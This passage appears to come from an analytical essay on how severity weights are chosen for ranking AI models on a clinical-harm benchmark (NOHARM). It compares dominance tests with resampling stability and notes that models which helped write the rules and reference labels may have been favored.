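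Claude Opus 5.5 passes the dominance test against all 19 other models, as long as the two lesser mistakes have equal weight and a miss has at least as much, because it has the fewest misses and the lowest total of all three error rates. Weights that meet these conditions can't change its rank, but a new sample could, since it missed 12 of 640 serious patients and GPT-6.1 Sol missed 13. The company finds no clear difference among the top five. It also acknowledges that Opus 5.5 helped draft the rules, and that the models ranked second and fourth wrote the reference for checking the labels on new cases, which may have favored all three.

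### Whether stability justifies the weights

Several research teams have chosen weights because they produce stable rankings. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) tested three sets of weights by comparing the rankings from two random samples of 5,000 items, and repeated this 1,000 times. The researchers kept 1:5:10, which gave the most similar rankings between samples. Freitag and colleagues chose MQM's weight for major errors partly in the same way.

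These tests check whether a new sample would give the same ranking, while NOHARM's checks whether slightly different weights would. NOHARM's test tends to favor steep weights, but resampling tends to favor gentle ones because they depend more on common failures, whose counts vary proportionally less from sample to sample.

Models A and B show how large the second effect can be. If their true failure rates equal the observed ones and failures occur independently, a new test of 1,000 runs each would again rank B as safer more than 99% of the time under 1:2:3 weights. Under 1:8:24 weights, it would again rank A as safer only about 65% of the time. An evaluator who wanted the most repeatable ranking would therefore pick 1:2:3, regardless of how much harm a "severe" failure caused.

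Stability is still useful. A buyer can do little with a ranking that changes with every new sample, and if the order holds across a wide range of weights, people who disagree about severity can accept the same result. But using stability to choose the weights assumes, without showing, that the ranking easiest to reproduce is the one that reflects harm. The OECD handbook says robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index.

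Weights chosen for stability also depend on which models are in the test. If a developer enters three new models, a different set of weights may become the most stable, even though a lethal dose is as harmful as before. An evaluator can avoid this by basing the weights on evidence about harm and people's values, then using the stability tests to report how much the ranking depends on the weights.
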